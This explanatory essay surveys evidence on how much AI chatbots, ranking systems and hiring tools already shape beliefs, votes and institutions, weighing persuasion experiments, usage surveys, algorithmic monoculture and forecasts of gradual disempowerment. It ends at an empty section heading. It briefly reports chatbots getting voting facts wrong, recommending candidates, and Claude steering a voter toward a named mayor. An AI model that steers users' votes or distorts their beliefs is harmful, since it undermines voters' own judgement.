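# How much influence AI systems already have on human thinking and institutions

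## What influence means and how widely AI is used

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, draft text, choose what people see online and help institutions make decisions about people. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, says its products have more than one billion weekly users. Some researchers think AI already has an outsized effect on people's beliefs and decisions and on how institutions work, while others think the effect is modest and slow. Researchers also disagree about whether the influence belongs to the systems or to the people who build and deploy them. Part of the disagreement is over what "influence" means, so two researchers can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the influence is large.

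### Influence as a difference

An AI system's influence is the difference it makes to what people believe, decide or do, compared with what would have happened without it. For example, in November 2024 Californians voted on Proposition 33, a ballot measure that would have let cities and counties impose rent control on single-family homes and newly built housing. Suppose a voter asked a chatbot what the measure would do, read the answer and voted no. If she would otherwise have read the official guide and still voted no, the chatbot saved her some time but didn't change her vote. If she would have voted yes, it changed her vote, and if she would have left the line blank, it added a no vote. Influence in this sense can be good or bad, so a chatbot that corrects a voter's mistaken belief influences her just as much as one that gives her a mistaken belief.

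Some voters already use chatbots to research candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat who photographed his primary ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for bullet points on each candidate. He checked some of the links and filled in the ballot on the spot. The research took him an hour, compared with perhaps 20 the time before, but the article doesn't show whether he chose different candidates as a result. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the reporters that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", because most voters would never spend hours researching their options.

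Researchers cannot observe the same voter both with and without a chatbot, so they compare groups. *BallotBot*, a survey experiment by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, randomly assigned 1,463 paid participants, all California voters, to two groups. Half got a chatbot that drew only on the state's official voter guide, and the other half got the guide itself in digital form. The chatbot group answered in-depth questions about a ballot measure 18% more accurately and 10% faster, but showed no gain on basic questions. A week later, the two groups scored the same on a quiz taken without either tool. After the election, the researchers found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, though their estimates for the vote were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

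Ash and his co-authors showed the guide to their control group, but only 54% of the participants who had received it in ordinary life said they usually or always read it. The chatbot might have made a bigger difference compared with reading nothing. It also ran on a small OpenAI model from 2024, and its makers built it to inform voters, not to persuade them.

### The kinds of system

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce language. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how developers then adjust the model with human feedback and written specifications of how it should behave. The provider can steer it further with standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. When Mia Taylor of Los Angeles sent Claude a picture of her ballot and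 asked whom to vote for, Claude gave no recommendation, because Anthropic trains it to avoid political answers that could expose bias. When she instead asked for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic options, Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

Writing and coding assistants use the same kind of model inside a document or a program, where their suggestions can end up in work that others take for the user's own. Systems that rank social media feeds and search results influence people who never asked them anything, by determining what appears first. Other systems score or screen job applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants. The people affected may never use these systems, which influence their lives through the official or manager who reads the score.

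Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One consumer example is Dots, an always-on agent that OpenAI made available to paying ChatGPT users worldwide in December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Agents change the question of influence somewhat, because an agent may take an action that its user would have taken differently or not at all.

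### From use to action

An AI system affects the world through several steps, and its influence can end at any of them. People have to use the product, encounter the particular message or output (which researchers call exposure), and accept it. The change then has to persist, and people have to act on it. In the BallotBot experiment, the improvement in answers did not persist for a week.

Political scientists have used a shorter version of this chain for decades. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) adopts John Zaller's rule that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. The paper criticizes almost all research on AI persuasion for skipping the first step, since laboratory studies pay people to view the message.

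Skipping it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two systems in a hypothetical state with ten million voters both push people towards voting no on a measure. One is a chatbot that a campaign built to persuade voters. The other is an AI-written summary at the top of search results that happens to lean slightly towards no.

| Step | Campaign chatbot | Search summary |
|---|---|---|
| Use: voters who use this kind of product | 5,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
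| Exposure: those who meet the message | 10,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Acceptance: those who change their minds | 1,000 (1 in 10) | 3,000 (1 in 1,000) |
| Persistence: half still hold the view on election day | 500 | 1,500 |
| Action: four in five of these vote | 400 | 1,200 |

The chatbot has a hundred times the summary's effect per contact, but it changes only a third as many votes because it reaches fewer people. If it reached the summary's three million people, it would change 120,000 votes. The table also assumes that every change goes in the same direction. If the summary pushed some readers towards yes and others towards no, thousands of people could change their minds with almost no net effect on the result.

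Wide use multiplies harms too. Sharma and colleagues used automated sorting to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to leave users with distorted beliefs, and found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand. They point out that even this low rate amounts to a meaningful number of people at the present scale of use, although a conversation with this potential may not have distorted the user's beliefs.

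### Four senses of "outsized"

Calling an influence outsized means comparing it with something else, and the comparison depends on whether influence is measured per contact, per dollar, in total or by who controls it.

The influence of a single AI conversation can be compared with that of one other message on the same question, such as a campaign advertisement, a news report, a friend's opinion or an expert's advice. Chen and colleagues had some participants talk with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points (for example, from 40% to 53%), and about 5 points remained after five weeks. In a second experiment, which compared the chatbot with ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, the chatbot again had no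 advantage. Both experiments used Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so the results reflect an earlier stage of the technology.

Influence per dollar is judged against whatever else a campaign or company could buy with the money, chiefly advertising. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, against $100 for conventional campaigning. This comparison is fragile because they assume that a video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect as a real-world online advertisement, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. They took the 1% from the lowest answer among twelve experts they asked, whose median answer was 14%. With the median, the same calculation puts advertising at about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

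Measuring AI's total influence would require comparing it with everything else that reaches the same population, including the news, advertising, teachers, family and friends. Chen and colleagues find chatbots weakest by this measure. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk with their chatbot, and fewer than one in a hundred of those who saw the advertisement exchanged at least two messages with it. They estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce some 57,000 votes, while a month of video advertisements on YouTube, reaching 42 million people, would produce about 21,000. Both estimates amount to roughly one vote for every two thousand people reached.

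But the obstacle in that calculation is getting strangers to use a campaign's own chatbot. A provider whose product people already open every day doesn't face that obstacle, and outsiders can now pay to reach its users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the advertising business inside ChatGPT reached $1 billion a year in revenue within 200 days of its launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. This shows that advertisers can buy exposure to ChatGPT's users, but an advertisement differs from an answer that argues a case, and the revenue figure doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

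The last sense of influence concerns control, similar to the ownership of newspapers, broadcasters and search engines. A provider's choice of training or instructions can tilt millions of conversations in the same direction at once, so even a weak effect per conversation could matter. Friends and experts err in many directions, so their mistakes partly cancel out. The market is concentrated, though less than it was. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the data firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Together, the two still held about 70%.

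The New Republic reports that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in mid-2026 to treat steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. It is unclear whether chatbots push voters in a common direction. Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers who study chatbots' answers about elections told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. If answers vary from user to user, some of the tilt may cancel out after all.

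### How many people use AI, and for what

Faisal reports that at a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February. The one billion users OpenAI announced in July were for all its products, including its programming tool Codex. CTV News notes that OpenAI reached that milestone less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, while Facebook needed six years. These user counts are OpenAI's own, and a weekly user may be someone who asked a single question.

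Surveys give more information about depth of use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, reports that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter do so every day. Just over half never use them, and roughly seven in ten of these non-users think they are unlikely to start within a year. Use varies greatly with age. *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. People mostly named practical uses.

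| What people use chatbots for | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images and videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

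Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. More people encounter AI through search. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of all adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were unsure whether they did. About three in ten said that chatbots help them stay informed, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt their ability to do so. Because these figures rely on people's beliefs about their own use, we cannot tell from them what the same people would have known without AI.

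Records of actual conversations are consistent with the survey. According to Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, researchers from OpenAI and Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and classed 51.6% of use as "asking", meaning that the user wanted information, advice or a perspective to improve a judgement, rather than to have a task done. Ahrefs also reports that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. It puts Google at 13.7 billion searches a day, though much of what people send ChatGPT is not search.

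Elections account for a small part of AI use. Recent surveys put the share of Americans who use chatbots to learn about elections at 10 to 15%, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. That is still tens of millions of people. Just before the 2026 midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

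## The view that AI's influence is already outsized

The case for this view doesn't depend on elections, or on any single conversation changing someone's mind. A handful of models take part in an enormous number of everyday conversations, and a slight lean in each could add up to a large effect on society. No single author sets out the whole argument, but the pieces that different authors supply fit together like this:

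1. A few models talk to a very large public.
2. These models stand between people and their sources, so people often read a model's account of a news story or a law instead of the original.
3. People talk to the models often, and about personal matters.
4. The same tilt reaches everyone at once, because so many people use the same few models.
5. Institutions adopt the models' output and pass it on to people who never used the tool.
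6. Therefore AI already has an outsized influence on beliefs and institutions, even if its effect in any one conversation is small.

None of the five premises is a claim that anyone changes their mind. Proponents usually fill that gap by multiplying a small effect by a large number of users. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users came to hold some opinion because of it, that would be 1.2 million people, although an experiment with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss so small an effect. But changes in opposite directions cancel out, as with the hypothetical search summary, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4.

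### From reach to belief

Traffic to generative AI websites is concentrated in three companies, which together drew about 91% of visits in October 2026. ChatGPT took 55.7%, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%, according to figures from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb that 林 reported in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026). The figures leave out phone apps. The ranking is less settled than the concentration, since Claude had only 2.3% a year earlier.

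ChatGPT also does more of the work that search engines used to do. Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product, said its search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a report in the newsletter Big Technology. OpenAI counts a search each time a user's question leads ChatGPT to search the web. The figure therefore measures how often ChatGPT consults sources for users, but not whether users open them.

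In *Why governing AI means governing cognition*, an essay on the World Economic Forum's website, Pramod calls language models "cognitive infrastructure". The views are the author's alone. Pramod argues that these models mainly influence how people understand things and make decisions, and that a small number of organisations increasingly control them. These are claims about the present, but the essay's figures cover investment, energy use and time saved at work, and none measures a change in anyone's judgement. Pramod treats automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine because its output looks confident and neutral, as a risk but does not estimate how common it is.

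*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how frequent use of AI could change people's beliefs. Belief offloading happens when someone relies on an AI system to form or maintain a belief, somewhat as people rely on their phones to store phone numbers. It has three conditions: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of the system's output (uptake), then reasons or acts on it (formation), and continues to do so in other situations and over time (integration).

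Their example of belief offloading is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain, and months later she still shops there. She and her friends have come to see her as rather posh, although by her own values she would have picked the cheaper Aldi. If the chatbot had told her that Waitrose was nearer but more expensive, and she had chosen Aldi, she would have offloaded only the search. Someone who asks for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then makes up her own mind isn't offloading a belief either.

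Belief offloading is a demanding standard because its three conditions correspond to acceptance, action and persistence in the chain from use to action. It is also slightly inconsistent, since the formal definition requires all three conditions, but according to the discussion that follows, the first two may be enough. Researchers using different versions could count very different numbers of cases.

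The paper contains no measurements. Guingrich and colleagues leave open whether there are measurable signs that a belief picked up from a chatbot will last. They argue that because most users talk to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, an update to one of these models could shift many people's beliefs in one direction. They also allow that other people may still influence a person's beliefs as much as AI does, or more.

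*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the present, that the use of language models is "already causing shifts in scientific and cultural institutions". Its evidence about scientific institutions comes from a large machine-learning conference, where AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews and those reviews stressed different criteria from the human-written ones. This is a clear example of premise 5, because a researcher who never uses AI can still have a paper judged by an AI-written review. But the different criteria don't show that the conference accepted different papers. The evidence about culture is weaker, because it comes from a 100-person writing experiment and AI edits to 86 student essays, and neither observed a cultural institution.

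### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious work cited for this view is mainly a forecast. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason, which they think people overlook, is that these systems need human workers, thinkers and officials to function. If AI replaces those people, both kinds of control weaken, even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its operator asks.

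| System | Why it serves people now | What further adoption could do | What the paper says AI already does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn wages and spend them | Wages dry up, and firms respond less to human buyers | Makes "some small amount" of choices, in product recommendation, trading and logistics |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin their hosts tend to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas without needing people | Suggests phrasings and influences what people create |
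| State | Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers and officials who can refuse orders | Governments live off AI profits and automate their security forces | Drafts contracts and analyses legal documents |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, as happens in some oil-rich countries whose governments need little tax from their people. Any company or country that held back from using AI would also risk losing out to rivals that did not.

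The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role, and on competition pushing institutions to use it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-risk scenarios, treats it as a hypothesis that assumes uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century and that individual humans still guide most economic activity, though people sometimes cite them for nearly the opposite view of the present. They wrote this in January 2025, before the agents of 2026, so the "small amount" of choices may have grown. They propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create. They leave these measures for others to develop and report no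 results.

Later authors sometimes drop the condition. *Memetic Capture* (2026) says of the cultural part of the scenario that "this is not a speculative future". As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, citing a single work from 2014, years before today's chatbots. Sharma and colleagues link their ratings of Claude conversations to the same scenario more cautiously. They suggest that people working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and that if those assistants distort their users' values, economically important work could drift away from what humans want. This is also a forecast, which their conversation data don't test.

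### Algorithmic monoculture

Premise 4 has a closer counterpart in computer science called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and so make the same errors. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a crop that everyone has planted.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. The table compares five tools that make unrelated mistakes with one tool that all five employers share.

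| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Applicants, five separate tools | Applicants, one shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 328 | 800 |
| One | 410 | 0 |
| Two | 205 | 0 |
| Three | 51 | 0 |
| Four | 6 | 0 |
| All five | Fewer than 1 | 200 |

Each employer makes 200 mistakes in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. But the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 1 in 5 with the shared tool, compared with about 1 in 3,000 (0.2 to the fifth power) with separate tools.

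The same arithmetic applies to beliefs. Suppose five friends each ask a chatbot a question that it gets wrong 20% of the time. If they use different chatbots that err independently, a majority of the friends will be wrong only about 6% of the time, and the others can usually correct whoever is mistaken. If they all use the same chatbot and get the same answer, all five will be wrong 20% of the time, and none of them will have a different answer that could reveal the mistake.

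A shared algorithm can lead to worse results overall even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that hire one after the other. Each firm does better using an accurate public ranking than its own less accurate one, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two hires together can be worse than if each firm had used its own ranking, because the second firm picks the next name on the same flawed list and adds no new information.

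Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that critics overstate the danger. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share a tool, so the table above, which counts who passes a screen, doesn't show 200 extra people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan add that human errors coincide too, since hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The objection to shared tools they find most compelling is that when everyone relies on the same early impressions of candidates or products, nobody tries the underrated ones, and the mistake can last indefinitely. In their simulations, separate groups that didn't share information found the better of two options more reliably than one group that shared everything.

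Having several AI companies seems to solve the problem only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is to be expected, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

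The best field evidence comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of four million applications to 156 employers, all of which used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model then recommended them for the position or didn't. The models turned down 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were turned down for all four, compared with the roughly 3% expected if every decision had been independent at that rate.

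But not all of that excess need be error. Some applicants may suit fewer jobs than others, and even perfect tools would often agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where the rejections did look independent. However, those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree. The exclusion was also far from total. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. The study shows that reliance on one vendor can link decisions across employers, but it covered specialised scoring models and didn't measure how strongly chatbots link such decisions.

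### Predictions and the weakest premise

The view makes testable predictions. When a provider changes how its model answers a contested question, its users' opinions should shift in the same direction, compared with those of people who use other chatbots, and the shift should outlast the conversations. Institutions that adopt the same model should start to make more similar decisions and more similar mistakes, including in cases involving people who don't use AI themselves. If AI use kept growing and none of this happened, that would be strong evidence against the view. Kulveit and colleagues' forecast needs separate tests of whether human labour's share of income falls as AI spreads, and whether governments that rely less on taxing workers also become less responsive to them. A flat labour share today wouldn't refute the forecast, because it concerns a level of automation that economies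 haven't reached.

Premise 4 is the weakest of the five. Models often make the same errors on exam questions, but that doesn't show that they lean the same way on matters of opinion, and chatbots' answers about elections can vary from user to user. Premise 3 also weakens it. Guingrich and colleagues warn that a chatbot with a memory of past conversations will tend to give answers that match its user's existing beliefs. That would be influence, and perhaps harmful, but it would entrench people in different positions and could leave average opinion unchanged. Chatbots are more likely to lean the same way on questions where users have no prior view to echo, such as how to vote on an obscure ballot measure or which supermarket to choose in a new town.

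## The view that AI's influence is ordinary and slow

Sceptics argue that AI has almost no effect on most of its audience and, separately, that institutions are slow to absorb the changes it does cause. The first claim is a reply to the argument that a small effect on each person adds up to outsized influence across an enormous audience. Political scientists and media researchers support this reply with evidence that persuasion is hard. The second claim comes from computer scientists who expect AI to transform society, but more slowly than many AI executives predict.

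The strongest argument that AI has only a limited persuasive effect is that people are hard to persuade. Party loyalty, often formed early in life, filters the political information they take in. Their attention is limited, and political messages compete for it with entertainment and with each other. They also discount sources they distrust. AI that writes better arguments doesn't remove these obstacles, so its influence should resemble that of earlier campaign tools, which was real but small and hard to detect.

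### Two alarms about elections

Cambridge Analytica is the standard example of a false alarm. The data firm obtained information about millions of Facebook users without their consent and sold microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to individuals. Many people credited it with swinging the 2016 US presidential election and Britain's vote that year to leave the European Union. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that critics at the time dismissed the firm's supposed powers as marketing hype, and that later research has largely debunked them. The election results could not settle the question, because nobody can rerun an election without the firm's advertisements.

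Similar warnings preceded the elections of 2024. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI-made imitations of politicians to an atomic bomb. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* describes real incidents, such as robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that reached up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters and discouraged them from voting. But it reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI altered results. That finding alone rules out little, because a shift of a few thousand votes would go unnoticed in most national elections. Experiments provide better evidence for the sceptics' view.

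### The small-effects tradition

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people and 49 political advertisements during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch current campaign advertisements or, as a placebo, a car insurance advertisement. The average political advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

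A small average effect might hide large effects on a few susceptible people. Coppock and his co-authors looked for such effects and found little sign of them. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, independents were no easier to persuade than partisans, and effects in swing states were similar to those elsewhere. This matters for the Cambridge Analytica story because targeting helps only if some people respond much more than others. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* qualifies the finding with a larger archive from later campaigns. It covers 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020, and reports small but meaningful differences between them. A campaign that tests many versions can therefore gain something by running the best ones.

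In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) studied real campaigns rather than surveys. They pooled 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine studies with Working America, a group that sends canvassers door to door. Where the data allowed, they estimated the effect on voters the campaign actually reached. The table gives their average estimates and 95% confidence intervals (the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well).

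| Type of contact | Average effect on support, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of election day | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, personal contact only, with the new studies added | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
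| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact near a general election persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. They attribute this to most voters siding with their party and having already heard what they care to hear from both sides by the last weeks of a campaign. Incompetent canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Its canvassers also won support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio in August 2016, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

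On ballot measures, which carry no party label, the average effect is about one voter in 31. So even the research that sceptics cite most often shows a sizeable effect on the kind of question where voters would least resist a chatbot's lean.

### Attention, distrust and AI

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply this research to AI. They argue that AI-made misinformation can matter in an election only if AI produces more falsehood than reliable information, the falsehood gets people's attention, and those people find it persuasive. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and treat attention as the main bottleneck. The internet already holds plenty of false stories that hardly anyone reads, and most of the people who do read them went looking for them, so extra supply changes little unless demand also grows.

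Simon and Altay doubt that repeating a message would succeed where a single message fails. They cite a field experiment that exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Another experiment removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on their political knowledge, turnout or opinion of the candidates.

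Distrust is another obstacle. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and information, and 7% used it for that purpose. The 7% figure may already be out of date, since larger shares of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they get news from chatbots or read AI summaries in search results.

Simon and Altay accept that mass persuasion sometimes works. When Queen Elizabeth II died, people believed the news at once because sources they trusted all reported it. People also change their minds when they meet a strong argument, and Simon and Altay agree that chatbots can supply one, for instance against a conspiracy theory. They expect people to trust language models more as the models become more accurate, which would eventually undermine the argument from distrust but not the argument from attention.

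In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, from September 2026, Simon accepts that chatbots persuade people well in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether the purpose is to swing an election or to help people quit smoking.

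In an earlier essay, Simon sees a bigger danger in how institutions use AI in their own work. Many governments, parties and news organisations already have little public trust, and people in many countries expect AI to make them worse. Careless use, even with good intentions, could lead citizens to think that the news is unreliable or that elections are no longer fair. Simon adds that this could happen even if politicians hardly used AI to meddle, so long as people believed that they did. This is a forecast, and the essay has no measurements of trust before and after an institution adopted AI. It also fits poorly with the idea that AI's influence is small, since a general loss of faith in elections would be a very large change in belief, and AI would have contributed to it without itself persuading anyone.

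### Fast capabilities, slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the clearest recent statement of the claim about pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology does.

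Proponents of this view use medicine as their main example. AI may well accelerate drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI cut discovery to one year without shortening the trials, discovery would be four times as fast, but patients would still wait nine years instead of twelve.

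Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. They say many AI executives believe in the potential and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, which is why they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Defenders of existing professions and rules understand the bottlenecks well but tend to treat present arrangements as fixed. The "missing quadrant" of the title refers to people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

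After finding a bottleneck, this group asks whether society should remove it, for example by making drug testing faster without making it less safe. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that nonetheless needs serious reform. They also want much more work on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Their article announces a new research organisation, so it mostly gives reasons to expect slow change rather than measurements of it. The bottlenecks it describes mainly affect institutions. A hospital needs evidence, money and trained staff before AI alters its treatments, but a person can believe a chatbot's answer without anyone's approval. ChatGPT's rapid growth suggests that individuals have faced few obstacles to using it. AI could therefore change people's beliefs quickly even if it changes institutions slowly.

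### Objections and replies

Much of the research that found small effects tested messages that couldn't respond to voters, whereas a chatbot can address a voter's particular doubt. Kalla and Broockman's figure for phone calls and doorstep conversations is still close to zero, which partly counters this objection. But its range extends to 1.66 points, or one voter in 60, and Working America's canvassers followed a script. The figure also concerns choices between candidates, which party loyalty makes hard to change. On a moral question, LGBTQ rights, the same two researchers found large and lasting effects from doorstep conversations, according to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*. The evidence from advertising is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a long conversation, especially outside partisan contests.

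In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) agrees that the best models now out-persuade expert humans in studies, but sees no evidence of this outside them, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use the models. This challenges anyone who predicts election outcomes from laboratory results, but it is weaker evidence that the influence is absent. An effect on one voter in a thousand would not be visible in a national result, and people running a covert operation have no reason to publish their figures. Getting people's attention is also much less of a problem for a provider whose chatbot they already use.

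Small effects can decide close contests, as Coppock and colleagues point out. Suppose a campaign reaches a million voters shortly before a general election. At a rate of one in 800, it gains 1,250 votes, enough to elect a candidate who would otherwise have lost by 1,000. But the range in the table runs from a loss of 2,900 votes to a gain of 5,500, so the campaign couldn't count on that gain. Coppock and colleagues also measured the effect of one more advertisement in a race where hundreds of thousands had already aired, so their estimate doesn't show how much the whole campaign achieved.

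A natural reply is that almost anything can decide a race that close, including a good turnout drive, so AI would be one ordinary cause among many. This is convincing for a tool that both sides can buy, but less so for a provider whose model leans toward one side, because the losing side has no equivalent to counter it.

AI could also help campaigns find the few voters who can be persuaded. Working America looked for such voters in 2016 by running early experiments, then concentrated on the groups that had responded. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition would have, though this estimate rests on weaker evidence than their randomised experiments. If AI made such testing cheap, smaller campaigns could do it too, but this is still speculation. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy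 Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about costs, arguing that AI amplifies what good and bad actors were already trying to do. A challenger with little money can now produce professional campaign materials, and a foreign intelligence service can write disinformation in a language its staff barely know.

AI's influence could grow slowly and still end up large. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, both of which remade daily life. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) argues that with the 2024 elections over, attention should move to longer-term risks, including the concentration of wealth and power and the decline of trustworthy sources of information.

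Kapoor and colleagues can accept all of this, since they value slow change partly because it gives society time to adapt. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about what happens to institutions during the change. Kapoor and colleagues think reformed institutions can guide the transition, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push those institutions into replacing the people who keep them responsive to human needs. Slow adoption today is compatible with either outcome, because the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual.

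## How researchers measure influence

Both sides of the dispute cite experiments, usage records and surveys, but these measure different things. An experiment can show that a conversation with a chatbot changes minds, but not how often people would have such conversations in ordinary life. A company's records can supply that frequency, though they don't show whether the conversations changed anything. Most of the evidence on AI's influence comes from six study designs, each prone to different errors.

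### Survey experiments

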